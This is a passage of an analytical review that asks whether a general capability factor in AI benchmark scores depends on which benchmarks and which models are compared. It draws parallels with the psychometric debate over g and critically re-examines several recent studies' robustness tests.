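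As a rough illustration, if every benchmark correlated 0.7 with release date (an invented figure), removing the effect of date would lower the correlation within categories from 0.79 to 0.59, and the correlation between categories from 0.68 to 0.37. The component's correlation with a cyber test would then be 0.74 in the balanced battery but 0.58 in the one with five maths tests. So a factor can look robust across six years of models and still, among models of the same age, depend noticeably on the mix of tests.

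### The same dispute about human tests

Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about how much the choice of tests matters. Spearman held that the exact content of the tests hardly matters for measuring *g*, because all of them draw on it. He called this the "indifference of the indicator", and researchers still rely on it. Haworth et al. (2009) combined six twin studies from four countries, although the studies had used different tests. They calculated a *g* score within each study and treated the scores as comparable, on the grounds that *g* scores from diverse tests correlate highly.

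The best-known objection came from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he accepted that intelligence tests all correlate positively and that analysts can always describe them with one conspicuous factor. But he wrote that the factor's exact definition "varies from one set of tests to another".

Thurstone's argument used Spearman's check for a single factor. For any four tests, the correlation between A and B times the correlation between C and D should equal the correlation between A and C times the correlation between B and D. Thurstone observed that it is easy to assemble several batteries that each pass this check, then take a few tests from each to form a new battery that fails it. Each original battery has its own single factor, and the statistics don't determine which of these factors is *g*.

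The two-domain example follows this pattern. In the battery of five maths tests and one cyber test, any three maths tests and the cyber test pass, because both products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A battery of five cyber tests and one maths test would also pass. Two maths tests and two cyber tests fail, because one product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the other is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

According to Thurstone, Spearman dealt with this problem by using perceptual tests as the reference and calling their common factor the general one. Thurstone replied that there might be psychological reasons for this choice, but that it was statistically arbitrary, since one could equally well start from verbal or arithmetical ability. An analyst who uses maths benchmarks as the reference for general capability in AI would similarly need to justify that choice from outside the data.

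Later studies measured how much the surrounding tests matter. Floyd and colleagues describe an experiment that Robert Thorndike published in 1987, using 65 tests from the US Army Air Forces. He divided 48 of them into six batteries of eight, then inserted each of the other 17 tests into every battery in turn and recorded its loading on the general factor. If a loading depended only on the test itself, it would be the same in all six batteries. The correlations between loadings from different batteries had a median of 0.85 and a minimum of 0.52, so loadings depended mostly on the test itself and partly on the other tests in the battery.

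Floyd and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer set of tests, and the mix of tests seems to have affected the results. Major notes that 43 percent of the tests in their batteries measured either verbal knowledge or reading and writing. The inserted test of verbal comprehension had clearly higher loadings than the other inserted tests, and in many cases its loading was 1 or more, which would make it identical to the general factor. The mix may not fully explain this, since Major also cites research on other batteries in which verbal tests loaded highly because the reasoning tests were narrower and had more variance of their own.

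In 2004, Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues addressed Thurstone's point more directly by comparing the general factors from three complete batteries of 11 to 17 tests that the same people had taken. Floyd and colleagues report the correlations between these factors as 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Timothy Keith and colleagues had earlier compared batteries of 12 and 18 tests and found a correlation of 0.98.

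Johnson's later study of Dutch seamen, *Still just 1 g*, was a harder test in some respects. The men were very similar in age and had a somewhat restricted range of ability, which would usually lower correlations between tests. The batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Even so, the correlations between the batteries' general factors fell below 0.95 only when they involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, a battery of four pattern-completion tasks.

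The Cattell result may have arisen because four tests are too few, or because the four are too much alike. Johnson and her co-authors leaned towards the second explanation and suggested that a good measure of *g* needs both verbal and figural content, but Major considers the question unresolved. The method gives some support to the second explanation, because having few tests should mostly make a correlation between estimated factors less certain, not lower. If all four tests also draw on skill at completing patterns, that skill becomes part of their common factor and lowers its correlation with the other factors.

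Critics of *g* also object that general factors from different batteries may correlate highly only because the batteries sample the same set of abilities. In the two-domain example, suppose two batteries share no tests but each contain five maths tests and one cyber test, with correlations of 0.8 between tests in the same domain and 0.3 between tests in different domains. Their first components correlate 0.95, although both are poor measures of cyber ability. If the second battery instead has five cyber tests and one maths test, the correlation drops to 0.49. High agreement is therefore convincing evidence of a general factor only when the batteries differ in content.

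The Dutch study partly meets this objection, because its batteries were heavy on perception and dexterity while most intelligence tests rely more on language. But all five were still ability tests, and general factors from batteries built for different purposes seem to correlate less strongly. Kaufman et al. (2012) compared the general factor from tests of cognitive ability with the general factor from tests of school achievement. The correlation averaged 0.83, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 and generally increased with age. The average correlation is strong, but it leaves about 30 percent of the variance in one factor unexplained by the other.

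Epoch AI's medians imply a similar figure for AI, 0.86. This is the median correlation between categories (0.68) divided by the median correlation within them (0.79), which roughly removes the variance specific to single benchmarks. The same calculation gives 0.38 in the invented example. The AI figure is probably inflated relative to the one from Kaufman et al., because differences between generations of models raise both medians and push their ratio towards 1.

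## What happens when benchmarks are removed, added or reweighted?

The most direct way to find out how much a factor depends on its set of benchmarks is to change the set and see whether the models' ranking on the factor changes. Analysts usually compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.9 means that the rankings disagree on 5 percent of pairs.

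### Removing benchmarks

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests identifying such models by the first principal component of a small battery of benchmarks. A model would qualify if it scored at least as high as a reference model chosen by the regulator. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

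The demonstration used 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options), GPQA Diamond, MATH (only the hardest level of this competition-mathematics test) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The first component accounted for 69 percent of the variance and the second for 18 percent. The weights were almost equal, ranging from 23 percent of the total for HumanEval to 26 percent for MMLU-Pro. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine models qualified, including GPT-4o itself. OpenAI's o3-mini came first and its o1-preview second.

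Hobbhahn and colleagues then removed one benchmark at a time. The tau between the new rankings and the original was 0.91 to 0.93, so 18 to 23 of the 528 model pairs switched order. With two benchmarks removed, tau was 0.80 to 0.88. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to every score also gave a tau of 0.91. They concluded that the method is robust enough for practical use, although they call the tests preliminary.

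High values are expected here because the reduced battery is part of the full one. Even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, the sum of all four would correlate 0.87 with the sum of any three. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a tau of 0.67, or 0.50 with two benchmarks removed. The reported values are well above these, so the benchmarks share something, but a tau of 0.91 is less impressive against a baseline of 0.67 than against 0.

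Another of their tests, which removed models, has a similar problem. With only three of the 33 models left, tau still averaged 0.81. But removing models can only change the ranking by changing how the method scales and weights the four scores. Most positive weights on those scores will produce similar rankings, so the result mainly shows that the exact weights matter little.

The four benchmarks are also much alike, since all consist of short, self-contained problems with answers that are easy to check. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended adding two tests of longer work, SWE-bench Verified for software engineering and MLE-bench for machine learning, but didn't include either in the demonstration. Their results therefore can't show whether such tests would rank the models the same way.

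Some of the scores are also wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues note this and warn that there may be other cases. At least three more rows look faulty. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 80.5 percent of the HumanEval problems but scored 1.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25 percent. Llama-2-13b scored zero on three of the four benchmarks. Llama-2-7b scored 8 percent on MMLU-Pro but 73 percent on the hardest MATH problems, slightly more than o1-preview. The 73 percent may be an estimate, since the study filled in a few missing scores.

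Tau averages over all pairs of models, but a regulator mostly cares about the models near the threshold. If MMLU-Pro is removed from the published scores, GPT-4o mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, ranks above GPT-4o and so would qualify as having high-impact capabilities. With only GPQA Diamond and MATH left, the faulty Llama-2-7b row would rank eighth and also qualify.

### Reweighting benchmarks

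*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analyzed a much larger table, the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, IFEval (following instructions), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). Across 4,576 models, the first component accounted for 76 percent of the variance, and the effective dimensionality was 1.7 out of a possible 6.

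BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96 overall and at least 0.88 in each of seven subgroups of models. An equally weighted average therefore gives a third of the total weight to two benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, the benchmark least related to the others, changed it by 0.30.

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible division of the total weight equally likely. The top model changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. But many of these weightings were extreme. On average, the heaviest benchmark got 41 percent of the weight and the lightest got 3 percent. When they kept the weights closer to equal, typically between 12 and 21 percent each, the top model changed in 12 percent of the draws.

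The model that ranks first under equal weights ranks 441st of 4,576 on MATH, so ranking first overall is weak evidence of ranking first in a particular subject. The model is still in the top tenth on MATH, though, so this example doesn't show that the average is a poor guide to mathematical ability.

The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. Sha and Zhao ranked the models using every set of four benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from all six. Tau ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. When they used only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which they chose for being relatively independent, tau was 0.84 and just five of the original top ten models stayed there.

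Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ranking somewhat, even though the benchmark is redundant. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.95, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth and about a third of all models moved by more than 100 places. A move of 100 places is only about 2 percent of the list. Many models on the leaderboard are variants of the same base models and have similar scores, so small changes to the set of benchmarks can reorder them.

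Most of *BenchScope* concerns pass/fail scores on single questions, and effective dimensionality is too high for such data. Suppose two questions measure exactly the same ability, but 90 percent of models pass one and 10 percent pass the other. Every model that passes the hard question also passes the easy one, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.11, so the formula treats them almost as separate dimensions.

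Sha and Zhao estimate that this roughly doubles the effective dimensionality, and they treat their figures as upper limits. Their highest figure is 33, for one version of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. For another version, the figure is 29, but only eight components exceeded what shuffled data would produce, and at most two or three reappeared reliably when they split the models into random halves. The leaderboard figure of 1.7 doesn't have this problem, because it uses whole-benchmark scores. But their formula centres the scores without standardizing them, so benchmarks on which models differ widely influence the figure more.

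### Predicting the scores that are missing

If a factor captures something general, it should predict scores on benchmarks that a model hasn't been run on. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tests this with a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23 percent of it filled. The method describes each model by its average level and two other numbers, and learns from the other models how scores on each benchmark depend on those numbers. With half of each model's scores hidden, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. The error was about 8 points for predictions based only on a model's average standing, and 10 points or more when each benchmark's average score was used as the prediction.

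The method also worked on two other collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever, with a median error of 2.9 points on each. Guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever. The method's advantage was smaller on HELM because the models' scores differ less there.

In one experiment, the researchers predicted scores on each of 43 benchmarks after removing all other benchmarks in the same category. For example, they predicted a mathematics score without using any other mathematics scores. They detected no change in the error. But predictions got worse when they removed only the benchmarks that correlated at least 0.85 with the one being predicted. This suggests that categories such as mathematics or coding are a poor guide to which benchmarks rank models similarly.

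These tests are easier than predicting results on a new benchmark because the method always has some other models' scores on the target benchmark. It needs those scores to learn how the benchmark behaves, so it can't predict anything about a kind of task that nobody has tested.

The researchers also simulated the release of a new model by predicting the scores of each of 27 models from older models and a few of its own results. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is misleading because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so once ten are known, its median error is essentially the smallest of the 11 real errors. It fell from 5.7 points with five known scores to 0.5 with ten. The distortion is smaller for models with many scores. With ten known, the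 median error was 4.2 points for GPT-5, which has 67 scores, and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79.

Each added benchmark tends to improve the predictions less than the one before. The researchers checked how often the predictions put two models in the right order on a benchmark where their true scores differ by at least five points. Predictions based only on GPQA Diamond scores got 79 percent of pairs right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding BrowseComp, which tests web research, raised this to 82.5 percent, and using ten benchmarks raised it to 89 percent. Part of the increase is automatic, since known scores count as correct here too.

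The median correlation between a benchmark and its best single predictor among the other benchmarks was 0.97. The benchmarks below had the weakest correlations, so they were the hardest to predict from another single benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with best predictor, ignoring sign | Median error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (OLMES suite) | Safe behaviour | 0.62 | 5.8 |
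| MRCR v1 | Use of long texts | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading documents | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Complex function calling | 0.85 | 11.4 |

None of the five is a conventional exam in mathematics, science or programming, the subjects that dominate most batteries. The safety suite comes last, perhaps because refusing harmful requests depends more on a developer's choices than on a model's general capability.

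The high correlations for the other benchmarks are less reliable than they look. Two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be compared, and with so few models, a search through dozens of candidates can turn up a strong predictor by chance. The paper attributes the 0.99 correlation between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a search benchmark, to the small number of models they share.

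### Replacing one index with another

A stricter test is to replace the whole index. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) did this while measuring how far the best model in each academic paper was behind the strongest one available at the time. On the ECI, the median gap was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150).

Gringras and Salahshoor then repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena ratings and the Intelligence Index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Across the 53 models with both an ECI score and an Arena rating, the two measures had a correlation of 0.93 and a rank correlation of 0.92. This is stronger evidence than agreement between a battery and part of itself, because Arena ratings come from people's votes on conversations, not from fixed questions. The correlation is also higher than the 0.84 between the ECI and the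 scores that Krsteski and colleagues derived from agent benchmarks. But Gringras and Salahshoor don't report the correlation among models of similar age, which is probably lower.

Their main conclusions, that the median paper was behind the frontier and that the gap was growing, held on all three measures. They also counted the papers that failed all three of their quality checks, one of which was for a large gap to the frontier. These made up 8.9 percent of papers with the ECI, 7.9 percent with Arena ratings and 10.8 percent with the Artificial Analysis index, although each measure covers a somewhat different set of papers.

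For papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, the median difference between the two models did change. It was 12.6 points on the ECI and 112 on the Arena scale, but zero on the Artificial Analysis index. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why it was zero. Their procedure may have matched both models to the same entry, or the index may give such models the same score.

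They had also planned to compare the ECI with versions built from only some of its benchmarks, including one that used mathematics and coding and another that used knowledge and writing. Those two would have had no benchmarks in common. The paper doesn't report the results of these comparisons.

### Batteries with no benchmarks in common

None of the studies discussed here has divided its benchmarks into separate batteries and compared the resulting rankings, as Johnson and her co-authors did with tests taken by Dutch seamen. An analyst could do this by splitting the benchmarks in half and correlating the general factors from each half, ideally among models of similar age. Near-duplicates such as BBH and MMLU-Pro should go in the same half, because separating them would make the halves agree. The analyst should also use only real scores, or estimate missing scores separately within each half,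 because estimates based on the whole table would carry information from one half to the other.

The analyst would need to split the benchmarks both at random and by content, because the difference between the two results shows how much the mix matters. If each half has n benchmarks with an average correlation of r within a half and c between halves, equally weighted sums of the two halves correlate

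nc / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Epoch AI's overall median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Using that value for both r (the correlation between benchmarks in the same half) and c (the correlation between benchmarks in different halves), two random halves of five benchmarks each would correlate at 0.93. If each half covered a different category, r would be 0.79 and c 0.68, and the correlation between the halves would drop to 0.82. A much larger drop would be strong evidence that the general factor is an artifact of which benchmarks were included.

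Hobbhahn and colleagues published enough scores for a very small version of this test. There are three ways to split their four benchmarks into two pairs. For each split, the table shows how well the rankings from the two pairs agree when both benchmarks in a pair have equal weight.

| First pair | Second pair | Tau, all 33 models | Tau, without the four faulty rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond | MATH and HumanEval | 0.75 | 0.71 |
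| MMLU-Pro and MATH | GPQA Diamond and HumanEval | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro and HumanEval | GPQA Diamond and MATH | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Without the faulty rows, the two rankings disagree on about 14 or 15 percent of model pairs. Unrelated benchmarks would have a tau of about 0, so this is considerable agreement for batteries of only two tests. But in all three splits, the top model differs: o3-mini ranks first on the benchmark pair that includes MATH, and o1-preview ranks first on the other. All four benchmarks consist of short academic problems, so this comparison doesn't show whether batteries that differ more in content would also agree.

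### Which features of the factor are stable?

The broad order of the models stays the same under all of these changes, and most disagreements are between models with similar scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predictions based on half of each model's scores correctly ordered 84 percent of all pairs of models and 92 percent of pairs whose true scores differ by at least five points. The strongest models are harder to identify. The predictions recovered 84 percent of the models in the top 30 percent of a benchmark, but only 72 percent of those in the top tenth. The average benchmark in the table has about 20 models, so its top tenth is two models. These figures all overstate the accuracy of the predictions, because the rankings combine predicted scores with real ones.

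The share of variance explained by the first component is less stable than the broad order. The same paper repeated its analysis on parts of the table with no missing scores. The share was 90 percent with 4 benchmarks and 42 models, 78 percent with 7 benchmarks and 11 models, and 87 percent with 10 benchmarks and 7 models. The models changed along with the benchmarks, so the change in benchmarks may not explain all of the difference, but the percentage from a single table is not a fixed property of AI models.

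The second component changes even more, although part of it may be real. In this table, four of the five models that score highest on it are Claude models, similar to the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found. Very hard mathematics is at the opposite end from Claude in both studies. But in Epoch AI's data, agent tasks were at Claude's end, while here coding and long texts are at Claude's end and web research is at the opposite end. An analyst naming the component after its benchmarks would therefore choose a different name in each study.

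## How much of the factor comes from which models are compared?

Two skills can be unrelated among models of the same age and still correlate strongly in a table that spans several years. Suppose a table holds two equally large generations of models. Within each generation, maths and coding scores are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The newer generation is better at both by d. The generation averages then lie d/2 below and d/2 above the overall average, which adds d²/4 to each benchmark's variance and the same amount to the covariance between the two benchmarks. The pooled correlation is therefore

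(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

The correlation is 0.5 when the gap between generations is 2 standard deviations and 0.8 when it is 4. With five such benchmarks, the first component would account for 60 percent of the variance across both generations at the smaller gap and 84 percent at the larger one, but only 20 percent within either generation.

The gap between generations can even hide a trade-off. If maths and coding scores correlate at −0.3 within each generation, a gap of 2 still produces a correlation of 0.35 when the generations are pooled.

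The pooled correlation reflects a real difference, since the newer models in the example are better at both skills. It is useful for comparing an old model with a new one, but not for choosing between two models of the same generation. Whether the correlation counts as a population artifact depends on which of these comparisons the factor is supposed to support.

Any trait that raises all scores together, such as model size or shared ancestry, has the same effect as a new generation. Developers produce many variants of a single base model by training it further, merging it with others or compressing it, and the variants inherit most of its strengths and weaknesses. A table with 200 variants of a strong base model and 200 of a weak one therefore contains little more information about how skills correlate than a table with two rows.

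### How closely scores follow release date

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models' release dates with their success rates at the largest computing budget tested. Kendall's tau was 0.94 on hacking challenges, 0.87 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal), and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam. It was only 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and 0.07 on HealthBench. Most of these values could have come from samples of just six models, so they are rough. Still, if scores on a benchmark don't rise with release date, the time trend can't strengthen its correlations with other benchmarks. HealthBench was also among the hardest to predict from any other single benchmark.

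The first component also tracks release date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), linear predictions from training compute or release date accounted for more than 91 percent of the variance in the first component (R² > 0.91). Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variance in scores on the dominant factor. Release date probably predicts scores better for the strongest models of each period than for a mixed set, since small, cheap models also come out every month. That may explain part of the difference between the two results.

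### Removing the time trend

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 246 of the 546 model-benchmark pairs have a score, so he ran the main analysis on the 19 models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance, with nearly equal weights on the five benchmarks.

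He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted. Release date accounted for 47 percent (GSM8K) to 72 percent (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. All ten correlations between the remaining differences were positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of their variance. Without GPQA Diamond, 22 models had complete scores, and removing the time trend lowered the first component's share from 93 to 81 percent.

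The average correlation after this adjustment was 0.71. Krakauer compares it with 0.82 for the raw scores, but 0.82 is also his average for a different set of eight benchmarks. The first component of the raw scores explains 90 percent of the variance with nearly equal weights, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87. The time trend therefore seems to have contributed somewhat more than his comparison suggests.

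Krakauer also writes that effective dimensionality rises to 1.9 on the five benchmarks as reasoning models enter the data, but the eigenvalues in his table for the same benchmarks give 1.2. The table is more reliable here, because effective dimensionality cannot exceed 1.23 when the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variance.

The adjustment leaves some of the trend in place because a straight line misses the bends in S-shaped curves, like the ones Krakauer fits to the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. If several benchmarks bend at similar times, the leftover trend raises their correlations. The adjustment also doesn't account for differences in size and training budget between models released in the same month.

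But if newer models really do have more general capability, subtracting the trend removes genuine differences along with any distortion. The 77 percent is best read more narrowly, as showing that models ahead of their time on one of these five benchmarks are mostly ahead on the others too.

Zhu ran a similar check on a different battery. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. That drop of about 15 points is close to Krakauer's 13, though Zhu reports shares of common variance and Krakauer reports shares of total variance. Zhu's main analysis treats each configuration of a model as a separate case. When each base model was counted once, the drop grew to 24 points. Among the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3.

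### Did the factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

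Krakauer attributes the peak to every developer following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and the decline to specialization, especially the arrival of reasoning models. That is plausible, but the samples are far too small to establish it. The last period has only four models, and standardized scores from four models can vary in only three independent directions, so the first component would explain about 60 percent of the variance on average even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The observed 64 percent is barely above that. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too little data for a permutation test, and no second component passed the test in any analysis where he could run it.

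The earlier drop, from 92 to 80 percent, is also uncertain. A correlation of 0.73 across seven models has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes the previous period's 0.90. Averaging several correlations reduces this uncertainty only a little, since they are all calculated from the same seven models.

Krakauer found a similar drop, from 92 to 77 percent, when GPQA Diamond was included, with seven models in each period. He argues that the passage of time can't explain the drop, because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. A longer period usually includes models with a wider range of strength, which alone would raise the correlations.

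GPQA Diamond also affected the direction of the first component, meaning the relative weights of the benchmarks. Krakauer added the models in order of release and recalculated the component each time. With only the four older benchmarks, no new model turned the component by more than 0.57 degrees. With GPQA Diamond included, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer considers this his most consequential result and takes it as a sign that the meaning of general intelligence changed once models began to use tools and long chains of reasoning.

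But a turn of 6.4 degrees is small. If five benchmarks started with equal weights of 0.45, it could lower any single weight to no less than about 0.34. The turn also depends on one model, since leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees. The result does show that a battery can hide the effect of the model population. DeepSeek V3 barely affected the component until the battery included a benchmark on which the model had an unusual profile.

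Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the first component from the scores. Afterward, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that gains in one skill come with losses in others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When the component weights the benchmarks nearly equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so positive values on some benchmarks must be offset by negative values on others. If the sums were exactly zero and the five benchmarks had equal remaining variance, the average correlation would be −0.25.

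### Separating size from capability

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He used scores on 19 kinds of BBH task from 4,395 open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranged from below 1 billion to above 140 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he fitted an S-shaped curve of scores against size and kept only the distances from it, the average fell to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the correlation, but most of it remains.

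He then built what he calls the structured capabilities model. It keeps the factor equation x = Lf + e but makes the hidden capabilities depend on size:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w contains one slope for each capability, and ε is how far a model's capabilities lie above or below what its size predicts. Because each capability has its own slope, size can raise different capabilities at different rates. Kearns first transforms the scores to undo the effects of guessing and of the S-shaped curve, so that a straight-line model can fit them.

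Ordinary factor analysis with five factors gave a dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the common variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

His own comparison undermines this conclusion. When he fitted the transformed scores without size, the largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor therefore broke up because of the transformation, not because the model included size. Size also accounted for about as much of the variance in the three new factors (38, 55 and 42 percent) as in the dominant factor they replaced (47 percent). Since his models let factors correlate, some of the general factor may have moved into those correlations.

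Including size improved the statistical model's fit on the two criteria that penalize extra parameters, but slightly worsened it on the measures of how closely the model reproduces the data.

Kearns also compared his structured model with the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, which use principal components as capabilities. He left out one of the 19 tasks at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80 percent of scores on the missing task to predict the strongest 20 percent. The mean squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for the observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task, about the order of events in time, accounts for about 70 percent of it. The much larger error for size alone shows that scores on other tasks contain a lot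 of information that a model's size doesn't.

This method can't answer the question for leading commercial models, because their developers mostly don't publish parameter counts. BBH is also a narrow set of short multiple-choice tasks.

### Contributors, architectures and tuning

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, treating many of them as versions of a few base models rather than as independent cases. Ilić and Gignac had handled this problem by deleting near-duplicates, but Hardy and colleagues kept the models and estimated how much of the variation in scores each kind of grouping accounts for.

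| Source of variation | Share of variance | Extra share from differences between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The large share for benchmarks only means that some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect how the models rank. With that share removed, contributors account for about 15 percent of what remains and architectures for about 7 percent. A contributor is a Hugging Face account combined with information on whether the model and its base are still available, so the category reflects training data, tuning recipes and computing budgets as well as who did the work.

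The last column is more relevant to the general factor because it shows how much a grouping's effect varies across benchmarks. For contributors and architectures, this share is smaller than the main one, so they mostly raise or lower all scores together, which strengthens the general factor. By contrast, deployment type, which covers instruction tuning, merging and similar choices, mainly changes which benchmarks a model is good at.

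Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of all variation is linked to model size, including size effects that differ between benchmarks, contributors and other groupings. The average effect of size alone accounts for 13.5 percent, or 26 percent excluding differences in benchmark difficulty. A strong general factor remained when they modelled size, deployment type and contributors together, and its relationship with size was very stable.

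### When a correlation changes sign

MATH and MuSR, two benchmarks on this leaderboard, show most clearly how correlations depend on which models are compared. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of about 0.5 between them across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 models (confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54). All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively in the full set, while six had clearly negative correlations in the subset.

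The reversal affects any combined score. If two standardized benchmarks have correlation ρ, a weighted sum with positive weights can correlate with both of them at √((1 + ρ)/2) at most. This maximum is 0.87 in the full set but only 0.42 in the subset, where a combined score would be a weak measure of either skill.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size in their introduction, but their later results don't fully support this. After they controlled for size, the correlation was still 0.32 among the 3,502 models of known size and −0.63 in the subset. Within the subset, the correlation was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Differences in size help explain why the correlation is so positive in the full set, but they can't explain why it is negative in the subset.

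Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each deployment type affects the part of benchmark scores that the general factor doesn't explain. Six of the seven types had opposite effects on MATH and MuSR. For example, models with a chat template did better on MATH and worse on MuSR than their general capability would predict. If the models in the subset are similar in strength but tuned differently, these opposite effects could outweigh their differences in general capability.

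The selection of the 188 models may have contributed too. They are the ones with public scores on every subtask, and well-known models are over-represented among them. Choosing models for their strength can create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one benchmark is included only if it is strong on the other. If two benchmarks correlate 0.5 across a large population of models with normally distributed scores, they correlate about −0.33 among the tenth of models with the highest total on the two.

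### Agreement among the strongest models

The same kind of selection affects any comparison of "frontier models", which are by definition chosen for strength. Correlations among them will be somewhat weaker even if the same general factor holds across the whole population. The effect is milder when models are selected by many benchmarks or by release date instead of by the two benchmarks being compared. A low or negative correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence that their developers face a trade-off, but it is good evidence that a single ranking can't be trusted to order those models on each skill.

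Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by the general factor after adjusting for size, tuning and contributor. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original, but the top of the ranking changed a lot. Of the roughly 40 models originally in the top 1 percent, about 90 percent stayed in the top 10 percent, but only one stayed in the top 1 percent. Part of this change comes from the choice of adjustments, so the new order isn't necessarily the correct one.

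Sha and Zhao also found that benchmarks agreed less at the top of the leaderboard. The effective dimensionality was about 2.5 among the strongest open models, compared with 1.4 in the upper middle.

Some common signal does remain among current commercial models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested this with scores on nine benchmarks from November 18, 2026, which included 19 models released since October 1. From the stronger half of these 19, the study paired models that ranked close together on eight benchmarks and checked whether their scores on those benchmarks predicted which model did better on the ninth. Predictions from all eight benchmarks were better than predictions from four. The models in each pair were released within seven weeks of each other, so general progress in the field can't explain much of that improvement.

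## What do the existing benchmarks leave out?

These analyses can only use benchmarks that somebody has built and that evaluators still run. Most kinds of work never become a benchmark, and those that do aren't a random sample. If the selection favours tasks that rank models in a similar order, a general factor will look stronger than it would across everything models do.

### How a benchmark gets built and kept

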